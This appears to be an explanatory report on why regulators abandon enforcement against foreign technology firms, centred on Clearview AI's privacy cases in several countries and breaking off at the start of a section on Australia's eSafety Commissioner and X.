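# Why regulators drop enforcement cases against foreign technology firms

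## How a regulator's case against a foreign firm can end

Regulators sometimes find that a foreign technology firm has broken their law, then stop pursuing the case before the firm has paid a fine or changed its conduct. This happens in competition law and in data protection, which governs the use of personal information. It also happens in online safety, where regulators check the systems platforms use to combat illegal and harmful material.

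The firm need not be a giant. The Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com, a US company, €525,000 for failing to appoint a local representative, meaning a person or company in the EU who receives official notices for a foreign firm and answers for it. The authority then had to ask whether it had any lawful way to collect the money. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, put that question to an outside lawyer. Kastlová (2024), in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, gave an answer of some fifty pages, most of it discouraging. (The GDPR, or General Data Protection Regulation, is the EU's main privacy law.)

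### The stages of a case

Procedures differ between countries, but most cases move through the same stages. *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024) describes the stages in Britain. It was published by Ofcom, the communications regulator, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom may learn of a problem from a complaint, a whistleblower or a news report. It can then send the firm an information notice, which is a binding demand for documents and answers. A firm that ignores the notice commits a separate breach. In September 2026 Ofcom fined the pornography site Xgroovy £700,000 for weak age checks and another £30,000 for failing to answer a notice on time, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running log of the regime by the law firm Reed Smith.

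After investigating, the regulator decides whether the firm broke the law. If it did, the regulator can order it to put things right, fine it, or do both. Ofcom can fine a firm up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The firm may then appeal, which can take years. Luxembourg's data protection authority fined a US online retailer €746 million in 2021, and DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) records that the country's Administrative Court dismissed the retailer's appeal only in March 2025. The last stage is collecting the fine. It gets the least publicity, and many cases against foreign firms fail there.

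### Eight endings

A case can stop at any of these stages, and news reports tend to use "dropped" for several quite different outcomes.

| Ending | What happens | Has the regulator dropped the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuance | The regulator withdraws court proceedings that it began | Yes, unless the firm has already given way |
| No further action | The regulator stops pursuing the firm, though an earlier finding may stay in force | Only if the firm has not complied |
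| Undertaking or commitment | The firm makes a promise, the regulator or court accepts it, and the case closes without a full ruling | No, it has settled |
| Agreed penalty | The firm accepts a fine, often a reduced one | No, it has settled |
| Closure on priority grounds | The regulator decides to spend its effort elsewhere | Yes, if the conduct continues |
| Transfer | Another authority takes the case over | No, though the case may die there |
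| Annulment | A court cancels the regulator's decision | No, it has lost |
| Unpaid fine | The decision stands and the firm does not pay | Not while the regulator pursues the debt |

In the right-hand column, a case counts as dropped if the regulator chooses to stop while the firm remains free to carry on as before. Annulment does not count because a judge makes that choice, although a regulator that could appeal and does not has also made a choice. A transfer may not involve a choice by the regulator either. Under the EU's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a firm has its main EU establishment leads cross-border data protection cases against it, so a national regulator can lose a case because the firm opens an office in another member state.

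Some cases close after the firm has done what the regulator wanted. Ofcom closed its case against First Time Videos, a pornography provider, after the firm had paid an £80,000 fine and blocked British users. It took no further action against two file-sharing services, 1Fichier.com and Gofile.io, and did not fine them. SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* reports that both had by then installed software that detects known images of child sexual abuse.

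Nippyspace, another file-sharing service, is harder to classify. It became unavailable in Britain, and seemingly elsewhere, around 15 June 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications closed its investigation into Nippyspace* reports that Ofcom then closed the investigation because enforcement was no longer an "administrative priority", but kept the option of reopening it. British users were no longer exposed to the service, so on the test above Ofcom did not drop the case. But the operator faced no penalty, and nothing in the closure stopped it from returning under another name. When a firm leaves the market during a case, calling the case either "won" or "dropped" overstates what happened.

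Settlements also need to be interpreted carefully. Ofcom's settlement procedure requires the firm to admit the breach in exchange for a smaller penalty. Other regimes accept a firm's promises, called undertakings, without any admission. An undertaking may bind the firm to the change the regulator sought or to something the firm already planned to do, and readers can tell which only from the terms.

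### Legal reach and power to compel

The complaint that a regulator "has no jurisdiction" over a foreign firm can mean two things. It can mean that the regulator lacks legal reach (prescriptive jurisdiction) because the country's law does not apply to the firm's conduct. It can also mean that the state lacks the power to compel (enforcement jurisdiction) because it cannot make the firm obey through assets, staff, intermediaries or courts that it controls.

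Suppose a firm in Country A offers a chatbot to people in Country B. It has 300,000 users there, but no office, employees or bank account. B's privacy law covers any service aimed at people in B, so B's regulator fines the firm €2 million. The firm ignores the fine. B's bailiffs have no power in A, and A's courts will not enforce the fine. If the firm later opens a sales office in B and keeps money in a local bank, B's law applies to it as before, but B's courts can now take the money.

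The leading case in international law on a state's powers beyond its borders is still the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. In it, the Permanent Court of International Justice, a forerunner of the International Court of Justice, gave states wide discretion to apply their laws to conduct abroad but barred them from exercising their power in another state's territory unless a rule of custom or treaty allows it.

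There is some dispute over how far a state's laws can reach abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* says a state needs only a "genuine connection" to what it regulates, and a substantial effect on its territory is enough, which is why many countries apply competition law to foreign cartels. Several states may have a good claim over the same conduct, and customary law does not rank them. Kastlová is more doubtful about the GDPR, which applies to firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, whether or not the effects there are substantial. She calls that reach "controversial at best". The British Act also reaches broadly, covering online services that have significant numbers of UK users or target the UK market.

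This dispute matters most when the regulator needs help abroad, because a foreign court or government that thinks the claim excessive is more likely to refuse. It matters less at home, because the regulator's own courts will normally apply the statute their parliament wrote.

The more common problem is that regulators lack the power to compel foreign firms to comply, as lawyers had foreseen. In 2002 the EU's privacy regulators, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, recommended that authorities apply the older EU privacy law to foreign websites only where there was "a reasonable degree of enforceability". Kastlová objects that this advice leaves each authority to work out in advance which cases it could enforce. She argues that authorities lack the capacity to do this and that legislators should have done it. The legal scholar Christopher Kuner, whom she quotes, thinks the GDPR's reach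 over firms outside the EU serves more to put them on notice than to seriously threaten enforcement. Another scholar, Dan Svantesson, calls this "bark jurisdiction". Both accept that a rule nobody can enforce may still influence firms that care about their reputation.

### Why courts do not collect another state's fines

Courts generally refuse to let a foreign regulator sue for an unpaid fine in the firm's home country, as an ordinary creditor could. In the UK Supreme Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP (in special administration) and others* (2023), Lord Lloyd-Jones, writing for a unanimous court, set out the "well-established and almost universal principle" that one country's courts will not enforce another's penal and revenue laws. He preferred to justify the rule by sovereignty, since imposing a tax or penalty is an act of state power and collecting it abroad extends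 that power into another country's territory. He was less persuaded by the other traditional reason, that judges might embarrass their own government by ruling on foreign laws, because British judges already criticise foreign states in asylum and extradition cases.

The case shows the limits of the rule. Denmark's tax authority sued to recover about £1.44 billion that it alleged fraudsters had obtained by reclaiming tax they had never paid. The court let the claim proceed because Denmark was suing as the victim of a fraud, as any private person could. A regulator suing to collect its fine cannot make that argument. Lord Lloyd-Jones quoted the jurist F. A. Mann, who listed claims for penalties among the "most firmly established examples" of claims that a foreign state cannot enforce in England.

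American law follows the same rule, which matters because many of the firms are American. In *Wisconsin v Pelican Insurance Co* (1888), the US Supreme Court held that the rule covers a state's suits for money penalties under its own statutes as well as criminal sentences. Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia have adopted one of two model laws on foreign judgments, and both exclude fines, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments* explains. The exceptions are narrow. Some treaties on mutual legal assistance provide for the enforcement of fines, but they deal with criminal matters, so they help a privacy regulator only if the breach amounts to a crime. A federal statute of 2000 also lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce certain foreign forfeiture orders.

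Kastlová concludes that a GDPR fine would "with very high probability" be unenforceable in the United States. Having a court in its own country confirm the fine first would not help the regulator, because American judges look at whether the award punishes or compensates. She also finds no precedent for enforcing a foreign penalty out of comity, the respect that courts show one another's decisions.

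Courts abroad are more willing to enforce awards that compensate than fines that punish. An Arizona court once recognised an order that a man pay the investigative costs of a Canadian securities regulator. The scope for recovering such costs may be small, though. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York refused to let Canada recover the costs of enforcing its tobacco taxes, reasoning that enforcement could not be separated from the tax. Individuals who win damages in their own courts have a better chance of collecting, since American courts presume in favour of recognising ordinary money judgments. So a privacy regulator that cannot hope to collect its own fine might do more by pointing complainants towards a claim for damages, which is one of the courses Kastlová suggests.

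None of this protects a firm that keeps assets in the host state, the country whose regulator is acting against it. The regulator can go to its own courts to turn the fine into a debt and have the firm's property seized. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) notes that the largest technology companies typically have assets in Britain. Such a firm cannot safely ignore a fine, so it has a strong reason to appeal if it objects. Unpaid fines are therefore likely to be more common among small firms with no local presence, and lost or abandoned court cases more common among large ones.

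### Five explanations for a dropped case

Lack of **legal reach** explains an outcome only where the regulator or a court doubted that the law applied to the firm. If everyone accepted that the law applied but the firm refused to obey, the regulator lacked the power to compel it, and a broader statute would not have helped.

A regulator may drop a case because it lacks **resources**, meaning staff, money or specialist skill. Ofcom regulates more than 100,000 companies and in 2025 had opened 21 investigations, covering 69 sites and apps. It acknowledges in its guidance that it cannot investigate every potential breach. It weighs the harm, the strategic value of a case, the resources and risks involved, and whether another agency is better placed to act. It is hard for outsiders to check whether a regulator dropped a case for lack of resources, because the regulator can nearly always point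 to a better use of its time.

**Access to evidence** is a problem because an official investigation on foreign soil needs that state's consent, even if the firm agrees. The US Federal Trade Commission has promised to help the Dutch and Irish privacy authorities, but the promises are not binding and cover only conduct that both countries prohibit. A regulator can also write to the firm directly. Ofcom had issued 197 information notices to businesses with US addresses by 26 February 2026, none through the UK-US legal assistance treaty, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Direct notices are quick and cheap, and they work when the firm is willing to reply.

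**Litigation risk** is the chance of losing in court, which may bring costs and an unwelcome precedent. It overlaps with resource limits, since a long trial uses up resources. The best evidence that it influenced a regulator's withdrawal is a setback in court shortly beforehand.

**Pressure from the home government** covers diplomatic, trade and legal measures by the state where the firm is based. A regulator has little reason to admit that it gave way to such pressure, so often the only evidence is when it dropped the case. That evidence is weak if a court ruling or budget change came in the same month.

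### How the cases were chosen

The following sections cover cases whose public record (decisions, judgments, official statements or reporting) is detailed enough to test the five explanations against one another. Several involve AI developers. The sections also include cases that regulators won, because an obstacle that was equally present in those cases cannot by itself explain why others failed.

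This sample is not random, so it cannot show how often regulators drop cases against foreign firms or whether they do so more often than against domestic ones. No complete register of cases and their outcomes exists. Even counts of fines are rough. DLA Piper notes that France's GDPR total may be too high because those fines cannot always be separated from fines under other laws. Many dropped cases are also never announced. A regulator may simply stop writing to a firm and publish no decision, so the sample over-represents large firms and public disputes.

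Regulators' official reasons may also be incomplete. When someone asked Ofcom how it picks foreign services for enforcement and how it decides which have links to the UK, it pointed to its published criteria and withheld the rest, citing legal privilege and a statutory bar on disclosing information about businesses. In reply to a separate request, Ofcom confirmed that it holds internal briefings for senior managers on US platforms' jurisdictional challenges.

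## Clearview AI: pursued by many privacy regulators, dropped by Australia's

Privacy regulators in Australia, Canada, Britain and at least four EU countries have pursued Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York. Their cases are useful to compare because they concerned the same product and largely the same conduct. An obstacle that every regulator met, such as Clearview's lack of a local office, cannot by itself explain why Australia's regulator dropped its case while others continued.

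Clearview's software crawls public websites, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and copies pictures of human faces. It measures each face and turns the measurements into a numerical code called a vector, which it stores with the picture and the title, description and address of the web page. A customer, usually a police force or another government agency, uploads a photograph of someone it wants to identify. The software searches for stored vectors close to the photograph's and returns the matching pictures with their links, which may lead to a name. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026) puts the database at three billion images in 2017 and 30 billion in 2023. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), a law firm's note on the British case, gives a figure of more than 60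 billion.

Clearview does not ask the people in its pictures for consent, and regulators built their cases on this. Its crawler also collects pictures regardless of where those people live, which made it hard to check whether the company was complying with the regulators' orders.

### Australia's order and the decision not to pursue it

The Australian Federal Police tried Clearview's service between 2019 and 2020. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which enforces the country's Privacy Act, investigated the company. On 14 October 2021 it issued a determination, or formal ruling, that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and had failed to take reasonable steps to comply with the Act's privacy principles. It ordered Clearview to stop collecting images from people in Australia and to delete the ones it had, but a determination cannot impose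 a fine.

Clearview challenged the ruling on 3 November 2021 in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider the decisions of federal officials. The tribunal found that the company had broken some of the privacy principles, but Clearview withdrew its challenge in August 2023, before the tribunal had decided what the company must do to remedy the breaches. The 2021 order therefore stayed in force, including the duty to delete.

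It was unclear whether Clearview had obeyed the order. In early 2024 the company's founder, Hoan Ton-That, told the news service MLex that it was impossible to tell whether "an Australian citizen or resident" was in any of the images, according to How's *OAIC won’t pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach*. Press reports at the time alleged that the company was still collecting images of Australians' faces. The OAIC (2024) replied that these reports contained nothing new and drew on statements Clearview had made to the tribunal in 2023, but it accepted that they raised questions about compliance.

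The questions fell to Carly Kind, who became Privacy Commissioner at the end of February 2024. She told a Senate hearing that they were "not easily answered". She said that Clearview was not present in Australia and that finding out whether it had complied was "a technical matter". On 21 August 2024 she announced that she was "not satisfied that further action is warranted".

In her statement, she said she had considered whether the OAIC should "invest further resources" in a company it had already investigated. She also cited the regulatory investigations Clearview already faced in at least three jurisdictions and a class action in the United States. She added that the company's practices were "troubling" and increasingly common because generative AI developers also gather data from the web, and she promised guidance for those developers. She did not say whether Clearview had complied.

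To enforce its determination, the OAIC would have had to seek an order from a federal court under section 55A of the Privacy Act, and the judge would have considered the question of breach afresh. The OAIC could have filed a certificate of its factual findings, which the court would have accepted as evidence unless Clearview rebutted it. But the OAIC would still have had to prove that Clearview had interfered with Australians' privacy and that it carried on business in Australia, without which the Act would not apply. If the OAIC also wanted the judge to consider Clearview's conduct since 2021, it would have needed evidence that the company had collected Australian faces after the determination or had kept the old ones.

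Even with a court order, the OAIC would have lacked the power to compel Clearview, which had no known staff or property in Australia.

Under the previous section's test, Australia dropped this case. Kind cited resources in August, and her evidence to the Senate suggests why the case would have been such a poor use of them, as proof would have been technical and expensive and the company was beyond the regulator's practical reach. Her point about other investigations is weaker, because a foreign regulator's order protects people in its own country, and by August 2024 none of the foreign regulators had publicly shown that Clearview had obeyed. Doubt about legal reach does not explain the choice, since the OAIC had won on breach and still maintained that its order bound Clearview.

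Infosecurity Magazine's *Australia Calls Off Clearview AI Investigation Despite Lack of Compliance* points out that Clearview had never shown that it complied. Greens senator David Shoebridge said the suspicion that the firm was still scraping "absolutely warrants further investigation".

### Proving whose faces are in the database

Ton-That's claim is partly true. Neither a face nor the vector computed from it reveals a person's nationality. The stored web address and page title offer clues, since a picture from a Perth school's website probably shows someone in Australia. But that picture might show a visiting teacher, and an Australian's holiday photograph might appear on an Indonesian hotel's page. Any filter based on such clues would miss some Australians and wrongly include some other people.

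A regulator is in a worse position because it cannot see the database. It could publish a new photograph of a volunteer after the date of the order, wait, and have the volunteer ask Clearview what it holds. Finding the photograph would prove that Clearview had collected images since the order, but not finding it would reveal little about the other billions of images. The OAIC's order was absolute (stop collecting, delete everything), so the regulator could not verify full compliance, which the company said it could not achieve.

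British Columbia's privacy commissioner faced the same claim but handled it differently. In early 2020, the commissioner's office began a joint investigation with the privacy regulators of Alberta, Québec and Canada. In their February 2021 report, the four regulators recommended that Clearview stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting facial images of people in Canada and delete the images it already had. Clearview replied that it had already stopped serving Canadian clients and that the other two recommendations were impossible to carry out.

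Clearview had told a court in Illinois, in a lawsuit under the state's biometric privacy law, that it would take steps to stop acquiring facial data from Illinois residents and would block its clients from searching the data it already held on them. The commissioner then asked why Clearview could not do the same for British Columbia. Clearview said this was not possible, but did not explain why.

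The December 2021 order banned Clearview from offering its service in British Columbia. It required only "best efforts" to stop collecting British Columbians' faces without consent and to delete those it held. Clearview objected that the wording was too vague to enforce. It said the commissioner had not specified whether the Illinois measures would be enough, and that "individuals" in the province was less clear than "residents".

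Two courts rejected these objections. In December 2024 the province's Supreme Court held that the commissioner could rely on what Clearview had said in Illinois and disregard its "bald assertion" that it could not do the same elsewhere, as Biometric Update reported. The Court of Appeal agreed in February 2026. Justice Iyer, writing for all three judges, said that courts routinely use "best efforts" orders in privacy cases because they can be tailored to the firm. She held that it was reasonable to require Clearview to engage with the commissioner and satisfy him about what it could do.

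A regulator with such an order does not have to prove that any particular face belongs to a local person. It can ask what the company has tried, compare the answer with what the company does elsewhere, and treat an unexplained refusal as a breach. France's data protection authority avoided the same burden of proof in a different way. In October 2022 it ordered Clearview to stop collecting French residents' data and to delete what it held within two months, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after that. When Clearview sent no proof of compliance, the authority imposed a further €5.2 million in 2023, without having to find any French resident's face in the database.

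Australia could also have used the Illinois measures as a comparison, but Kind's statement does not mention them. Using them might have made the "technical matter" easier to resolve, though it would not have given the OAIC any more power over a company in New York. The Canadian judges faced the same limit. When they called the order "enforceable", they meant that its terms were clear enough for a court to apply.

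### Legal reach after a firm has left

Clearview withdrew from the Canadian market in July 2020, during the joint investigation, and argued that British Columbia's privacy law therefore no longer applied to it. It said that a company has a right to stop doing business in a place whose rules it dislikes, and that a few trial accounts could not bind it to the province's law forever.

The Court of Appeal considered the periods before and after July 2020 separately. Before that date, Clearview was marketing its service in the province, and it did not dispute that this was a sufficient connection. The court held that the regulator still had authority over what Clearview had done there after the company left, and that this authority included orders about its future behaviour. The court quoted Justice Feasby, an Alberta judge, who said in a parallel case that the rule of law "would not mean much"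 if firms could escape an investigation by leaving.

Jurisdiction was harder to establish for the period after July 2020, when Clearview had no clients in British Columbia but its crawler kept collecting faces. Canadian constitutional law requires a "real and substantial connection" between a province and any outsider it regulates. Clearview argued that it had no such connection because its customers were all elsewhere and nobody had shown that any server was in the province. The court replied that the location of servers matters much less than it did twenty years ago. It found such a connection because Clearview's business depended on collecting faces from everywhere, including British Columbia.

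Clearview had given evidence that it could not exclude British Columbia from its crawler's work, to show that the order was impossible to obey. Justice Iyer instead took this as proof that access to the province was essential to the business. When a firm says it cannot tell whose data it holds, compliance is harder to prove, but the firm also has more difficulty denying that it collects data from the host state.

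Clearview raised a serious objection to this reasoning. If collecting data is enough, one photograph of one British Columbian might bring any company in the world under the province's law, and dozens of regulators could make conflicting demands of the same website. The court answered that the case concerned systematic collection on a scale of billions, not an "incidental touching" of someone's data, and it declined to decide the hypothetical cases. It relied on the Supreme Court of Canada to answer the concern about overlapping regulators. That court had said, in the context of securities fraud, that having several authorities pursue one scheme is "a feature, not a flaw". The comparison is less convincing when the regulators disagree about what is lawful, as they may with face search.

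Clearview applied in April 2026 for permission to appeal the case to the Supreme Court of Canada. By early June, the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed that written arguments were complete but listed no decision. Clearview has also challenged the orders of Alberta and Québec. Alberta's court has ruled on the merits, while a Québec court had ruled only on Clearview's request to keep material confidential, according to the Ontario Bar Association.

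### Britain's argument over scope

The British case shows how long a firm can contest a regulator's authority before a tribunal examines the firm's conduct. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice ordering it to stop obtaining UK residents' data and delete what it had. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions, and disputed the findings and the ICO's right to make them. The tribunal considered jurisdiction first.

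That question has two parts, because a case must fall within both the territorial and material scope of the GDPR. **Territorial scope** concerns the link between a firm and a place. A firm with no establishment in the UK is covered if, for example, its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. (Processing means almost anything done with personal data, including storing it.) **Material scope** concerns the kind of activity. The EU law excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law", such as a member state's national security work, and Britain kept a version of this exclusion when it left the EU. Clearview's conduct took place both before and after the change, so the tribunals had to interpret both laws.

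Suppose a police force in Texas uploads a picture of a suspect, and Clearview returns a photograph that its crawler copied from the website of a running club in Leeds. The ICO says Clearview was processing a British runner's data. Clearview says that if anyone was monitoring the runner, it was the Texas police, and that a British regulator has no right to interfere with them.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview, holding that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The tribunal agreed with the ICO that the case fell within the law's territorial limit. As the law firm Slaughter and May explains, it thought that only Clearview's clients monitored people, but that Clearview's processing was "related to" their monitoring. However, it held that the clients were all carrying out the work of foreign governments, which the law does not cover. Accounts that describe the ruling as a finding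 that UK law does not reach American companies are therefore mistaken.

The ICO obtained permission for a further appeal in January 2025, according to *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* by 11KBW, the barristers' chambers that acted for both sides. Privacy International, a British campaign group, joined the case in April to support the ICO. Three Upper Tribunal judges reversed the first ruling on 6 October 2025, in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

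On material scope, Clearview had relied on comity, meaning here respect for another state's public functions. It argued that its processing "intersects" with police and security work that only states do, so regulating Clearview would intrude on the states it supplies. The judges held that the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control for themselves, so a private company does not gain a state's exemption by selling to states. According to Ashfords, the judges also thought the earlier finding that all of Clearview's clients did police or security work "lacked specificity", since some of the clients were private organisations.

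The Upper Tribunal went further than the first tribunal on territorial scope. It held that automatically collecting and sorting data about people can count as monitoring, even without a person watching, if someone might later use the data to profile them. The judges compared this to a CCTV camera, which monitors a street from the moment it starts recording, even if nobody looks at the footage. Clearview's pictures show people drinking, smoking or attending matches, and its system stores them so that a client can bring together pictures of the same person. Clearview was therefore itself monitoring behaviour, and its processing was also related to its clients' monitoring.

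The ICO won this appeal, though its *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that the judges upheld only three of the four grounds. The fine is still not settled, because the Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to hear Clearview's substantive arguments, which no tribunal has yet decided. Biometric Update's headline, *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*, therefore overstates the result.

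On 19 December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. No ruling had been reported by early December. Clearview's written argument is not public. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out its three grounds from the document that Privacy International filed against it:

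- Clearview does not monitor the behaviour of people in the UK.
- Its processing is not related to its clients' monitoring.
- Even if it is, the processing falls outside the law because it forms part of a service to foreign states.

Privacy International argues that Clearview will lose the whole appeal if the judges decide that it does its own monitoring. Clearview does not claim state immunity, the rule that protects one state from another's courts, for its own activities, so the judges would not need to consider its clients. The CCTV comparison therefore matters more than the argument over foreign police, which has attracted more attention. According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), the company also argued that an order to delete data could end its business.

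The delay itself benefits Clearview considerably. UK law bars the ICO from collecting a penalty while an appeal is pending, and a firm does not normally have to comply with an enforcement notice during the appeal. Four and a half years after the decision, Clearview has paid nothing and has had no binding duty to delete data. If the ICO wins in the Court of Appeal, it must still defend the fine itself before the First-tier Tribunal. After that, it would have to collect the fine from a company in a country whose courts do not enforce foreign penalties.

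The ICO appealed even though it had lost the first round of litigation outright, probably in part because a broad exemption for suppliers to foreign governments would have put other companies out of its reach. The ICO stressed in its announcement that the decision will guide future cases. Australia's regulator had no such reason to continue, as it had no adverse ruling to overturn.

### Fines in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands

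Four EU authorities fined Clearview a total of about €96 million. Each could act alone because the one-stop-shop rule applies only to firms with an establishment in the EU, and Clearview had none.

| Host state | Decision | Amount | Main orders | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | October 2021 | No fine | Stop collecting, delete | Regulator took no further action in August 2024 |
| British Columbia | December 2021 | No fine | Stop offering the service; best efforts to stop collecting and to delete | Clearview lost two court challenges and sought a third hearing |
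| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete, appoint an EU representative | No payment reported |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting, delete | Appeal pending, nothing paid |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete | No payment reported |
| France | October 2022 and spring 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Stop collecting, delete | No proof of compliance, no payment reported |
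| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the breaches | Unpaid in mid-2025 |

When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said that other authorities had already fined Clearview but that the company "does not seem to adapt its conduct", Biometric Update reported. The authority had made its decision on 16 May 2024 and published it on 3 September, two weeks after Kind announced that Australia would stop pursuing the company. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists the breaches, which range from collecting biometric data without a legal basis to having no representative in the EU. The Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024) describes the four accompanying orders as effectively requiring Clearview to cease its current operations in the EU. Clearview would owe up to €5.1 million more if it disobeyed them.

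Clearview told Tech Monitor that the GDPR did not apply to it and that the decision was "unenforceable". Under Dutch law a firm must first object to the authority itself, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties* quotes the authority as saying that Clearview had not objected and so could not appeal. The Netherlands thus obtained within months a decision that the company can no longer contest, which the ICO has been seeking since 2022. Clearview still had not paid, and the additional penalty was accruing, according to an August 2025 update to Werner's (2024) *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*.

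The British regulator's fine is contested and the Dutch regulator's is final, but neither regulator has collected any money. Winning in court matters less against a firm with no local assets than against one with an office to protect. This makes litigation risk a less likely explanation for the failures in Europe and suggests that regulators lacked the power to compel compliance.

Regulators did have some effect on where Clearview sells. The British Columbia court thought the timing of Clearview's departure from Canada suggested that the investigation had caused it. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using the service was illegal and could bring them a fine, which it can enforce because they are in the country. But closing the local market to Clearview does not remove local people from its database. The company can still copy a Dutch woman's photograph from abroad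 and show it to a police force in another country.

### Going after the directors

Holding managers personally liable appeals to regulators because a company can keep all its money outside Europe more easily than its managers can stay away for the rest of their careers. When the Dutch authority announced its fine against Clearview, its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could also penalise the company's management for directing the breaches. He said it would have to show that the directors knew the company was breaking the GDPR, had the power to stop it, and failed to do so, thereby consciously accepting the breaches.

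Knowledge should be the easier part to prove against Clearview. By September 2024 five European regulators had fined the company and given their reasons, so its managers could hardly claim to be unaware of the objection. They could still say that they had taken legal advice and believed the GDPR did not apply, as the company has always maintained. The British ruling of October 2023 gave that belief some support until the Upper Tribunal reversed it. The chief executive, then Ton-That, presumably had the authority to stop the crawling. He has since left the post, and a regulator cannot simply transfer the case to his successor, because it must connect each manager to the breaches of a particular period.

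Even a successful case against a director might only lead to another fine that can't be collected. A fine on a director is still a penalty, so American courts would have the same reason to refuse to enforce it. It would hurt a director who owned a flat in Amsterdam or wanted to run a European business, but one who lived and worked only in the United States could ignore it, much as the company has. Two years on, the Dutch authority has announced no such fine, and the idea remains untested against Clearview.

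A criminal case is a stronger threat than a regulatory one because it can lead to an arrest warrant. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states set their own penalties in addition to fines, and Austria has made some unlawful uses of personal data a crime. Noyb argued that managers who ignore regulators could still face personal consequences, particularly if they travel to Europe. Criminal proceedings would also let Austria use legal assistance treaties that privacy regulators usually cannot.

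There are good reasons for doubt. The complaint only asks prosecutors to act. They would have to prove the case to a criminal standard, including each manager's state of mind, while a regulator needs to prove only the breach. The United States would be unlikely to extradite a citizen for conduct it does not treat as a crime. Without extradition, the strength of the threat would depend on how much the managers wanted to travel and how much of their life or business was in Europe. The threat would be far stronger for executives of a larger company with European offices, but regulators can usually collect fines from such a company anyway.

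### What American courts could do

The clearest change in Clearview's behaviour came from a lawsuit in the United States. In 2022 the company settled with the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group that had sued it under the Illinois biometric law. Clearview agreed not to sell access to its database to most US businesses, and to stop doing business in Illinois, including with police forces, for five years. No foreign regulator has obtained anything comparable. The ACLU did not need a treaty or a foreign judge's help, because Clearview is an American company and American courts can compel it to comply.

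Home courts have not solved the problem either. The settlement restricted sales but did not shut down the database, and Clearview's main customers, law enforcement agencies outside Illinois, could keep using it. In June 2024 Clearview agreed to settle a separate class action, which Kind cited that August, over its alleged misuse of people's photographs. A federal appeals court threw that settlement out in July 2026. The judges held that someone representing the nationwide class should have agreed to it before the lower court approved it, and called that class's benefits "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, reports that they saw the deal as designed largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment later. The class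 action covered people in the United States, so even a generous settlement would have left the Australian order unenforced.

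## Australia's online safety regulator and X

The social media company X, formerly Twitter, has repeatedly faced the eSafety Commissioner in Australian courts since 2023. Unlike Clearview, it still serves people in the country. The Commissioner's office, known as eSafety, enforces the Online Safety Act 2021, which applies to services that people in Australia can use, wherever the provider is based. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, was a director of public policy at Twitter from 2014 to 2016, according to the news site Information Age.

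eSafety dropped one case against X in 2024 and obtained nearly the maximum penalty in another in 2026. The regulator, the company, the Act and the court were the same both times. But in the first case eSafety wanted X to hide posts from everyone in the world, and in the second it wanted X to answer a questionnaire.

### The Wakeley stabbing posts

On 15 April 2024 a man repeatedly stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Wakeley, Sydney. An 11-second video of the attack spread online. eSafety asked the large platforms to act against it as "class 1 material", which includes films that Australia's classification board would probably refuse to classify. eSafety lists Meta, Microsoft, Google, TikTok, Reddit and Telegram among the companies that complied. Meta and Reddit took down the posts altogether, according to eSafety's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*.

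X did not act on an informal request, so on 16 April eSafety issued a removal notice requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure the removal of 65 posts. X agreed to geoblock the posts, which meant hiding them from users whose IP addresses appeared to be in Australia. But many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a connection appear to come from another country, and they could still watch the video. eSafety argued that X had to make the posts inaccessible to everyone.

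On 22 April Justice Kennett of the Federal Court granted a temporary injunction that gave X 24 hours to hide the posts behind a notice that no user could remove. X's lawyer had only just received the papers and had no formal instructions. The judge extended the injunction twice, first to let X prepare its evidence and then to give himself time to consider his decision. On 13 May he refused to extend it again.

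### Justice Kennett's reasoning

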